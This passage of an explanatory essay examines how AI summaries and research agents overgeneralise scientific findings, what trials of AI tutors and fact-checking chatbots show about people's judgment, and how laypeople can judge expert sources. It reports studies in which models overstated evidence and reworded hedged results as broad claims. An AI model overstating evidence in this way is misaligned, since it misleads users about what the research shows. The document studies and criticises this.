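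Feeling and performance don't always move together, though. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study of undergraduates in which those who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement with their work but did worse on a test than those who studied in the usual way. (Trials of AI tutors, which have a different purpose, have had mixed results.)

### How a finding grows when it is summarised

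A writer can simplify a text by replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack", which changes the wording but not the claim. A writer can also leave out who took part in a study, how long it lasted and how large the effect was, which makes the claim broader. The early experiments on the easiness effect changed mainly the wording, while AI systems often change the wording and leave out such details at the same time.

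Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for broader claims in 4,900 summaries by ten AI models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- It made an unquantified general statement, known as a generic, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".
- It put the result in the present tense ("surgery lowers the risk"), which extends it beyond the people studied.
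- It recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion like this. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one. The second column of figures is for summaries where the researchers told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means they didn't test the model with that instruction.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
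| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Asking the models for accuracy mostly made them overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries experts had written for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable.

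These counts include some fairly harmless changes. One abstract stated that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's change to "is associated" counted as a generalisation. The researchers checked only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether the broader claim was true. That is the right test for a summary, but not for an answer based on everything scientists know about a subject.

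Within each family of models, later versions mostly generalised more than earlier ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the exception. All ten models are now out of date. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) ran the closest test of recent systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, but they studied long research reports rather than short summaries. They used an AI pipeline to compare each report's main conclusions with the documents it cited. On the largest set of questions, the pipeline rated 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol as materially overstated, 51% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

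The true rates may be lower, because a human checker agreed with only 62% of a sample of the pipeline's warnings. The task and scoring also differ too much from Peters and Chin-Yee's to show whether models have improved since 2025. But newer systems clearly still overstate evidence.

### Who reads a generic broadly?

A broad sentence does little harm if readers supply the missing limits themselves. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by showing 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion was written as a generic, a past-tense statement, or a hedged statement with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was on five-point scales. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

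The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople, meaning people with no more than an undergraduate degree.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Most of the experts in the study were psychologists and biomedical researchers. Scientists from other fields didn't differ significantly from laypeople, although there were too few of them to be sure. If the pattern is real, caution about generics comes from knowing a particular field, including how often its results fail to hold up elsewhere, and general scientific training may not be enough. A psychologist who writes "people overestimate how much gossiping encourages others to open up" may mean something narrower than most readers understand.

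The AI ratings aren't evidence of beliefs. They may help explain why models write so many generics, but the study didn't test that link. The high ratings may also be partly justified. Many trials show that statins prevent heart attacks, so a model trained on reports of all of them should be more confident than a reader who knows of only one trial.

Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a single, moderately strong result. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, once with the explanation that it was "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", so not all language models prefer generics.

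### One trial in a sentence

One of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples comes from a trial of dulaglutide, a weekly injection for diabetes, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. The table compares this summary with the trial's abstract. The trial measured blood sugar using glycated haemoglobin, which reflects the average level over the previous two or three months.

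| Detail | Trial abstract | LLaMA's sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | Young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
| Comparison | Placebo | Missing |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Missing |
| Size of effect | Glycated haemoglobin fell by 0.6 percentage points on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher, and rose by 0.6 on placebo | "Effective" |
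| Body mass index | No effect | Missing |
| Side effects | More stomach and bowel problems than on placebo | "Safe" |

Some of these losses matter more than others. Few parents need the dose, since a doctor will set it. But dulaglutide is in the same family as the well-known weight-loss injections, so a parent might well expect it to help a child lose weight, and the trial found that it didn't. The missing comparison also matters, because "effective" could easily suggest that the drug works better than the child's current treatment, when the trial compared it with a placebo.

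A plain version can keep most of this:

> In a 26-week trial, a weekly injection of dulaglutide lowered blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes, while blood sugar rose in those who got a placebo. The drug didn't reduce their body mass index, and it caused more stomach and bowel problems. The trial doesn't show how well the drug works over several years.

This is longer than LLaMA's sentence but no harder to read. Readers can work out from it that the trial provides little evidence about 60-year-olds or weight loss, which they couldn't do from "effective and safe" alone.

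### Keeping an answer simple

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could have their systems report study results in the past tense. This would be easy, but it may not help much. In the later study by Peters and colleagues, people overall took past-tense conclusions to apply less widely than generics, but laypeople still read them much more broadly than psychologists did. It seems safer to state the limits of a study ("the trial included only teenagers") than to rely on tense to convey them.

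Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, has also reduced overstatement. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot can't change this setting, but its developer can.

Singha Roy and colleagues gave models the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Before this, GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Together, the two changes cut the share of materially overstated claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone did much less. The reports became 30 to 40% longer, and nobody tested whether readers understood them better.

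More faithful wording solves only part of the problem, because an accurate text can still make readers overconfident. Telling people that a claim is controversial, or that the subject is complicated, weakens the easiness effect but doesn't remove it. Warning labels on false claims made people more sceptical and keener to consult an expert, but they still found easy texts more persuasive than difficult ones. Salzmann and colleagues showed some of their students a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the effect and how to resist it, but the video made no detectable difference.

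These attempts all rely on readers to distrust their sense of having understood. An AI explainer could instead help users test that sense by following a short answer with a question about a new case, though the question would have to be optional. After the dulaglutide summary, it might ask whether the trial shows that the drug would help an adult. A wrong reply would reveal a gap the user hadn't noticed, and the system could then explain the point again.

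A fair trial of this idea would compare the short answer with and without the question. A few days later, it would separately measure what people remember, how well they can use it, and how confident they are. The answers would also need to be the same length and express the same amount of doubt, because both can change how sure people feel.

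## Can an AI system improve people's own judgment?

Someone who understands the dulaglutide trial perfectly may still believe the next headline about a miracle cure. An AI explainer that aims to build judgment has to help the person assess that headline too, even if they ask nobody about it. The test of this aim is therefore how well people judge new claims on their own after using the AI.

Becoming more suspicious of all claims isn't enough to pass this test. Suppose a woman rates how likely claims are to be true, and her ratings average 70 out of 100 for well-supported claims and 40 for poorly supported ones. Her discernment, the difference between the two averages, is 30. If a lesson on bad science lowers both averages by 15 points, she will believe fewer false claims but also fewer true ones, and her discernment will still be 30. Researchers therefore have to test people on both true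 and false claims. They also need a comparison group that never used the AI, because scores can change for other reasons.

A better score with the AI present is weak evidence that people's own judgment has improved, because they can get one by copying an accurate AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 for maths practice. The students solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without the AI. A version that only gave tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

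### A month of judging the news

Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues at MIT studied whether talking to a persuasive AI teaches people to recognise fake news. For *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, they recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67. Each took part in three sessions, two weeks apart, with four steps:

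1. Participants judged four news items on their own. Each item was a picture with a caption, and two of the four were AI-generated fakes.
2. They discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds. The system searched the web, examined the picture and tried to persuade them of the right answer.
3. They judged the same items again.
4. They judged new items on their own.

Accuracy on the items people had discussed rose by 21 percentage points on average. When participants started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks on the fakes and barely changed on real items.

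Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the AI. Some of the participants' comments fit this explanation. One said that the chatbot had checked the stories, so "I was fairly passive in this process". About a quarter went from doubting the AI to saying that it had taught them something, while the group's scores were falling. (The researchers sort participants into five types using such comments, but the types can't be very distinct, because the same passive participant serves as an example of two of them.)

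However, the evidence that the AI damaged people's judgment is weak. As the researchers acknowledge, they had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, so boredom could explain part of the decline. Tiredness could too, since the final items came after as many as 36 rounds of conversation. The researchers drew the items at random from a pool of 49 and describe no attempt to match them for difficulty, so the fakes in week 4 may have been harder.

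The judgments people made at the start of each session are a cleaner measure, because nobody had used the AI yet that day. Accuracy on these was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a plausible range from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so there may have been no real decline. The two declines also don't clearly differ, because the gap between them is 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points if the two measurements are independent. The study supports the more modest conclusion that three long sessions with a persuasive AI did not make people noticeably better at the task.

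Judging news pictures is also a poor substitute for judging scientific claims. People can sometimes spot a fake picture by its odd shadows, or by asking whether the event ever happened. Neither method helps with a claim that a food supplement prevents colds, because judging that claim means weighing many studies, and the conclusion may be only that it is "probably false". Still, checking other sources before believing something helps with both. If people don't pick up that habit from an AI that discusses news with them, they may not pick it up from one that discusses science.

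### Asking instead of telling

The AI in that study was built to persuade. A designer could instead make an AI ask questions that lead the user through the reasoning (Socratic questioning), offer hints before the answer, or wait for the user's verdict before giving its own.

Rani and colleagues had an AI classify their transcripts by conversational strategy and found some support for asking questions. Participants whose AI asked more guiding questions did better on fakes afterwards, without the AI (a correlation of 0.29), but slightly worse while using it (−0.18, which could easily be chance). But guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before people used the AI in each session. The researchers read this as a sign of learning over the month, but the AI may have asked more questions of people who already judged well. The researchers also tested many strategies,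 so one or two correlations of this size could have arisen by chance.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised experiment, which tested a Socratic chatbot on about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The experiment used genuine photographs with false captions. Some participants got the chatbot, and others got a written explanation, links to sources or no correction. The chatbot asked whether the caption matched the picture and the evidence, where the claim came from, and what other evidence there was. It gave its verdict only after asking all the questions.

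Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group's discernment was 0.097 standard deviations higher than that of the group without a correction. This gain was tiny, though larger than the estimates for the written explanation (0.042) and the links (0.019), neither of which was statistically significant. In a second test a week later, which people took without help, the advantage had gone. The chatbot group had lost about 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the uncorrected group, roughly cancelling its initial gain of about 0.07.

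Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may even have left Indian participants slightly worse at judging claims it had never discussed. This is possible, but the decline across all three countries fell just short of statistical significance, and a test showed no significant difference between the countries. It is safer to conclude that the benefit didn't last.

The experiment had no chatbot that stated the answer outright, so it can't show whether Socratic questioning works better than giving people the answer. It does show that a Socratic script can't force people to reason. At the end, the chatbot summarised its findings and asked whether participants wanted to continue. Only 76 of 6,280 logged conversations contained a substantive reply, and most of those accepted the verdict. An American man complained that the chatbot "just keeps saying the same thing".

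Experiments with students compare asking and telling more directly. *Beyond Access* (2026) describes undergraduates learning statistics with a guided AI, an unrestricted AI or none. The guided group had the highest average on all three quizzes that students took without help. On the quiz with the clearest difference, it scored 16 points higher than the unrestricted group and 23 points higher than the group without AI. But the groups were small, and the plausible range for the 16-point lead runs from just below zero to 33. The guided group had no advantage while students were practising with the AI available, so practice scores would not have shown any benefit.

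Delaying the AI's help may also protect learning. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students practised writing hints. On a later test, those who had AI help immediately averaged 4.75 out of 10, those who had it only after their own attempt averaged 5.67, and those who worked without it averaged 5.70. The delay seems to have avoided a loss in learning, but those students learned no more than the ones who never used the AI. Only 62 of the 97 students who took the first test took the last one. The group with immediate help had started with lower scores, so the researchers compared just 20 of its members, chosen for starting scores similar to those of the other groups.

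Two other results favour asking, but people still had the help when they were tested, so neither shows that they would do better on their own later. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment in which people recognised logically flawed statements more accurately when the AI's feedback was phrased as questions rather than explanations. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) reports that its 41 participants answered about 22% more questions when they could see hints.

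The study closest to judgment about science is *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026). In it, 270 secondary school pupils worked out how a community should respond to climate change. One group used an AI that asked for evidence and raised counterarguments but refused to make the decision. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions, and a third had ordinary lessons. The AI group's reasoning improved most, especially among pupils who more often checked the AI's claims against the sources.

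This is encouraging but weak evidence. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between the classes or their teachers could explain the result. Only the AI group had a briefing on how to check claims, which may have helped as much as the AI did. He also scored how thoroughly pupils worked through a decision, and a pupil can do that well while believing something false.

### What the trials of AI tutors add

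Trials of AI tutors measure how well students learn a subject rather than how well they judge claims, but they are much larger and show how much the effects depend on how people use a tool. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low ran one in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), involved 7,200 students. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

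| Trial | How students used the AI | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers built maths lessons around it for eight weeks | +0.26 on a maths test |
| Tennessee | Pupils could open it during remedial maths practice | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year on a maths test |
| University of Maryland | Students had access to it as part of their course | −0.37 in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |
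| 19 universities | Instructors designed tools for their own classes | +0.26 to +0.32 in assessments without AI |

The tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee both mostly asked questions instead of giving answers, so this can't explain why one trial found a much larger effect. In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced each topic, had pupils work with the AI in pairs and then led a class discussion. In Tennessee, pupils had to decide for themselves to ask the tutor for help, and few did. Their gains were about what the same practice software produces without AI. The two trials also differ in other ways, including what the comparison groups were doing. (Many of those in Tennessee used other maths software.)

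At Maryland, access to the tutor also reduced students' activity in the course's online system by 0.90 standard deviations, perhaps because they used the tutor instead of other course materials. The evidence that the tutor lowered grades is weaker. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Most instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing the answer. This fits the experiments on delayed help, but the trial was too small to show which features of the tools mattered. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the value of AI tutoring depends on a structure that helps students learn from their mistakes, although the students' gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant.

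AI systems can teach people who are studying a subject. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, improved as much with AI tutors as with human ones. But someone who asks an AI explainer about fluoride has no teacher to plan the lesson and no exam to prepare for, so their situation is more like the one in Tennessee.

### Skills people can learn without AI

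Educators have methods for teaching judgment that are older than chatbots. One is lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to find out what others say about its source. Professional fact-checkers work this way. Faced with a polished website about a food supplement, a lateral reader doesn't study its charts but opens a new tab and searches for the organisation behind it. (This requires judging a source rather than the science.)

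Another method is inoculation, also called prebunking. It warns people about a misleading technique and shows them a weak example before they meet it in real life. For example, a short game might have players promote a false health claim by inventing an expert, so that they recognise the trick later.

Jaidka and colleagues review what is known about how long such lessons last. Teaching lateral reading improves people's evaluation of sources, and a single inoculation can build resistance that lasts for weeks, in several cultures. But gains in media literacy wear off without reinforcement, and an hour of face-to-face training in India did not measurably improve people's ability to recognise misinformation. The effects of ordinary fact-checks were still detectable after two weeks in one four-country study but disappeared within weeks in another. The review doesn't cover how large these effects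 are, so it can't show how much a lesson in lateral reading helps.

Rani and colleagues add that inoculation works only if the teacher can anticipate the tricks people will meet, and that it often doesn't carry over well to other subjects. It could also teach suspicion rather than discernment, especially if every example in the lesson is misleading.

Neither of the two experiments on misinformation shows that an AI system can teach these skills. The chatbot built by Jaidka and colleagues came close to teaching lateral reading, since it led people through checking a claim's source and the surrounding evidence, but its benefit had gone within a week. The AI in the MIT study searched the web itself, so participants saw the results of checking without practising it. Both were also modest attempts at teaching, since nobody would expect a school pupil to learn lateral reading from one conversation.

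Jaidka and colleagues propose a better test. The AI would go through the whole procedure once. Then, over several claims spread out in time, it would leave out more steps with each claim and ask the user to supply them. It would also show the original source so users could check the claim themselves. With scientific claims, the AI might first explain who ran a trial and what other researchers concluded, and a week later ask the user what to look up about a different trial. This is still only a proposal, but it addresses a weakness of both experiments, in which people never had to check claims alone until the final test.

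### Do people want a lesson?

One objection is that people ask an AI explainer a question because they want the answer. If it replies with questions of its own, they may ignore it or switch to a system that answers directly.

The records from Tennessee support this objection. Almost every pupil (96%) tried the tutor at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reported that some pupils tried to talk the tutor into giving them the answers. When the developer made the tutor open automatically, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how much pupils used it.

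Pupils in another AI tutoring programme have shown as little interest. LA School Report says they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when they were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions.

Other evidence is more favorable to guided designs. Only 5% of the conversations in Sierra Leone focused on getting direct answers, although teachers were in the room and had set the task. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), participants said they preferred step-by-step guidance to immediate answers. One wanted the option of seeing the answer, "but not from the beginning". But what people say they want can differ from what they use. In the trial across 19 universities, 1,414 students wrote about what they valued in the AI tools. About half mentioned practice and exam preparation and 14.5% mentioned saving time, but only 2% mentioned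 help with critical thinking.

None of these studies let people choose between a plain answer and a guided one to the same question, which would be the fairest test of the objection. Pupils in remedial maths may also avoid help for reasons that don't apply to an adult curious about vaccines. But that adult has no teacher, timetable or exam, so they have even less reason to stay in a lesson they didn't ask for.

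It is also often reasonable to want an answer. A parent who asks whether two medicines are safe to give a child together needs to know now, and an AI that made the parent guess first would put the child at risk. Even when less is at stake, people don't have time to check everything themselves.

A designer can respect this by giving the answer first, then adding a short note on how to check it, such as which organisation reviews the evidence and what to search for. Readers who want only the answer can skip the note. Asking users to guess first makes more sense as an option for people who have said they want to learn or who are curious about a claim. The student experiments give some reason to expect that these users would learn more by attempting an answer, but the students weren't judging scientific claims from the news.

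## Should laypeople judge the claim or the source?

Lateral readers judge a claim by its source, for example by looking up the organisation behind a website. School science mostly trains people to judge the claim itself, for example by studying the website's charts. Several philosophers and education researchers think this is a mistake, because laypeople can't assess most scientific evidence, even after a few years of lessons.

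### Why nobody can check most science

The reasoning begins with epistemic dependence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the classic version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People believe far more than they could ever check. Hardwig's own examples include his beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car's carburettor needs rebuilding.
2. Checking often takes training or talent that a person lacks. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus, so he might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity.
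3. A layperson can still have good reasons to think that an expert has done the necessary research.
4. If such reasons didn't make a belief rational, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. That would be absurd.
5. It is therefore rational to believe the expert, and sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because an untrained person's own conclusion will usually be worse.

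On Hardwig's view, a layperson can raise objections, but only experts can tell whether they are any good, so the layperson may have to give up an objection "even though it still seems good to him". But it can be rational not to defer to an expert who is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, a layperson should suspend judgment if possible.

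Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 relevant events. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article, and a lay reader is even less able to check all of the work.

Hardwig holds that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim, because hearing about the case for a claim does not make that case stronger. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis" but still accepts that laypeople depend on experts. Almassi seems right. If a reliable doctor diagnoses an infection, a patient who knows nothing else has good evidence of the infection, even though the diagnosis adds nothing to the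 doctor's own test results. Likewise, a report that experts agree gives a layperson evidence, even though it gives the experts themselves no evidence.

### Competent outsiders

Osborne and Allchin (2024), in *Science literacy in the twenty-first century*, apply the argument to schools. They object to the "myth of intellectual independence", the belief that school science equips people to evaluate scientific evidence for themselves. They give the example of a claim that N95 masks can't stop the virus that causes COVID-19 because the virus is about 0.1 micrometres across and the holes in the mask are about 5. Someone who did well in school science would probably find nothing wrong with this reasoning. But specialists know that the virus travels attached to much larger droplets, and that small particles move about at random and get caught on the mask's many layers of fibres.

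Most people can follow the facts an argument leaves out, which take only a sentence or two to supply, but they can't tell from the argument alone that something is missing. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, for instance, people found an AI's arguments for conspiracy theories stronger than its arguments against them.

Laypeople can sometimes learn enough to judge the evidence, as people did in the polluted towns that Brossard and Lewenstein describe. Hardwig accepts that a talented person might avoid depending on any one expert, but never on experts altogether. The effort may be worthwhile for someone with a chronic illness, but it rarely is for someone with a passing question.

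The education researcher Noah Feinstein argued in 2011 that science education produces "marginal insiders". Bevan (2011) summarises his description of them as people who have glimpsed the content and methods of science but can't connect it with their everyday lives. Feinstein wanted schools and museums to instead produce competent outsiders, who recognise when science matters to them and can use sources of expertise for their own goals. Keren (2018), in *The Public Understanding of What?*, agrees that education shouldn't try to bring laypeople's understanding closer to that of expert insiders.

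Osborne and Allchin use "competent outsider" more narrowly, for someone who knows enough about science to judge whether a source is credible. This skill is probably easier to teach and test, but it leaves out part of Feinstein's idea. A sheep farmer who can identify the best radiation scientists still has to get advice from them that suits his own hills.

The narrower goal would still require a large change in schools. Osborne and Allchin find that fewer than five of the 200 targets in a leading set of American school science standards even remotely measure whether students can tell trustworthy scientific information from bogus claims. They would cut much of the detail that future scientists need, since about 86% of American workers have jobs outside science, engineering and related professions. But they would keep the major theories, partly because a patient who knows what a cell is can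 follow more of what a doctor says.

Slater, Huxster and Bresticker, in *Understanding and Trusting Science*, argue that people need to understand science as a social process. Someone can know that climate scientists agree without seeing why their agreement is a reason to believe them. In a 2003 speech, the novelist Michael Crichton said that consensus was the business of politics, and that science needs only one investigator who happens to be right. Slater and colleagues think many people also see science as the work of lone heroes, which makes agreement look like conformity. They would teach that scientists compete as well as collaborate, which gives them reasons to look for each other's mistakes. A claim that most scientists accept has usually withstood this scrutiny.

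This is plausible, but it was an untested hypothesis when they wrote the paper. They also doubt that a few isolated facts about how scientists work would be enough.

### The signs of a trustworthy source

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proposes five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their qualifications and reputation, their interests, and their track records. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives criteria citizens can use to judge scientific advice: whether experts are competent, honest and responsible in how they handle evidence, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. The table combines the two lists.

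| Sign | How a layperson could check it |
| --- | --- |
| Qualifications and standing | Search for the person's degrees, publications and position, and check that they are in the relevant field. |
| Agreement among experts | Look for statements by science academies or official review panels. |
| Interests | Read the funding statement in the study, and find out who employs the person and what they sell. |
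| Track record | Look for past predictions or treatments whose results anyone can now see. |
| Conduct in argument | See whether the person answers the critics' main objections or only repeats the claim. |
| Warning signs | Check whether the person avoids peer review, promotes crackpot theories or chooses to associate with people who do. |

Goldman points out that a novice who can't judge an expert's answers when they are given may be able to check them later, so relying on a track record need not be circular. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether one happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't, and it is then reasonable to place some trust in the people that person has trained.

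Agreement among experts is harder to use than it looks. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. The strength of their combined evidence is:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

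Suppose each expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Expert X is then four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false, so X's acceptance should take a novice from 50% sure of the claim to 80%. If expert Y accepts it independently, the novice should be about 94% sure, because both experts are 16 times as likely to accept the claim if it is true. But if Y copies X, Y's acceptance adds no evidence, and the novice should stay at 80% however many other people copy X.

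A scientist who looked hard for flaws in a colleague's work, and would have objected to any they found, adds independent evidence even without running a separate experiment.

To show why interests matter, Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies on the economics of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may also choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who sees only the favourable conclusion would want to know who funded the study.

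### Can novices use the signs?

Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply her criteria. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that the criteria are good but thinks laypeople can't use them when they most need to, in long disputes where both sides look credible.

On climate change, for example, a well-prepared lobbyist will often out-argue a scientist who has never learned to debate. Qualifications don't settle the matter either, because the physicist Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaigners who spread doubt, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Dissenters attribute the agreement among climate scientists to groupthink, and a layperson can't answer them without inside knowledge of how far scientists in that field ought to rely on each other. Climate scientists also have interests,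 since they need grants and prestige. Dissenters dispute even the temperature measurements that a layperson would use to check the scientists' track record.

Levy compares the layperson's position to "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert in one field passes judgment on a question in another. A specialist in the evolution of viruses is not a reliable judge of whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs, and someone with no expertise at all is unlikely to do better. He concludes that people use signs of expertise mainly to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor they have never heard of, but someone who thinks universities are corrupt won't be swayed by the title.

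This is a serious objection to Anderson's optimism. She acknowledges that public opinion on global warming lagged behind the scientific consensus, but she attributes the lag more to people's inclinations than to their abilities. The survey data fit Levy's account at least as well, since Drummond and Fischhoff found that people with more confidence in scientists were more likely to accept the science.

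However, most questions people ask about science, such as whether antibiotics cure flu, aren't the subject of well-funded campaigns to mislead the public, as climate change is. Levy grants that the signs filter out some unreliable sources, and that may be enough for a parent choosing between advice from a supplement seller and advice from a children's hospital. His objection also applies to judging the evidence directly, because that takes even more expertise.

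### Who is the source when an AI answers?

Goldman ends by asking what kinds of intermediary between experts and novices could make the novices' trust better justified. An AI explainer is an intermediary late in a long chain. Researchers run a study, reviewers weigh it against others, a model produces a summary, and the user reads it. Hardwig allows that a layperson can have good reasons to trust one person who has good reasons to trust another, provided the chain leads back to someone who has the evidence.

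Users therefore need to know whether the experts are reliable and whether the AI's answer reports them faithfully. Suppose a review is right 95% of the time and an AI explainer reports it faithfully 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, users get a faithful report of a correct review only 76% of the time. Users can reasonably treat the researchers and reviewers as the expert source, and the AI as something like a science journalist whose accuracy they judge separately.

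Agreement among experts is the easiest evidence to check through a chatbot, because the answer can name an academy or review panel and the user can look up its statement. Agreement among chatbots is much weaker evidence. Two models have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. In Goldman's formula, the fraction for the second chatbot could be close to 1, which would mean that its agreement adds almost no evidence.

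People who read about a study in an AI system's answer see the researchers' qualifications and funding only if the answer mentions them. The model itself has no degree, and its test scores, even if excellent, show only how well it does on the questions in the test. The developer also has an interest in the answers, because it gains when users like them, and users may prefer overgeneralised ones, as Peters and Chin-Yee suspect.

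A track record could in principle be a better sign of reliability for an AI system than for any person, since evaluators can score thousands of its answers. But the record covers only one version of the system and the kinds of question the evaluators chose. Users can't easily build their own record, because they rarely find out whether an answer about fluoride, for example, was right. This may be why the Danish survey found no link between experience with AI tools and knowledge about them.

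The way an AI system argues is the least useful sign of its expertise. Goldman thought that quick, smooth replies were weak evidence of expertise, because good coaching can produce them. Fluency was still a rough guide, since few people could talk at length about gravitational waves without having studied them. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that it no longer is. Two physicists marked AI answers to questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. They gave an ordinary assistant between 6 and 10 out of 10. They gave an assistant that drew on fringe physics between 0 and 2, although its answers were also fluent and detailed. Their co-authors who are not physicists could not have told the difference without help.

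The two physicists belonged to the research team, and nobody tested the answers on the public. Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that people are encountering such an assistant now. But the two sets of marks don't overlap, so the finding doesn't depend on fine judgments. A fluent answer from an AI system gives a layperson almost no reason to think it is correct.

The ordinary assistant got its good marks on well-established physics, but ordinary models did worse on an unusual request. Collins and colleagues asked several to write up an imaginary discovery involving a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun. Only one or two flagged this as impossible; the limit is about 2.5 times the Sun's mass. Few laypeople would have spotted the mistake, though newer models may well do better.

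An AI explainer can help by passing on the signs that users would otherwise lose. If someone asks how an N95 mask can stop a virus smaller than its holes, the answer might be:

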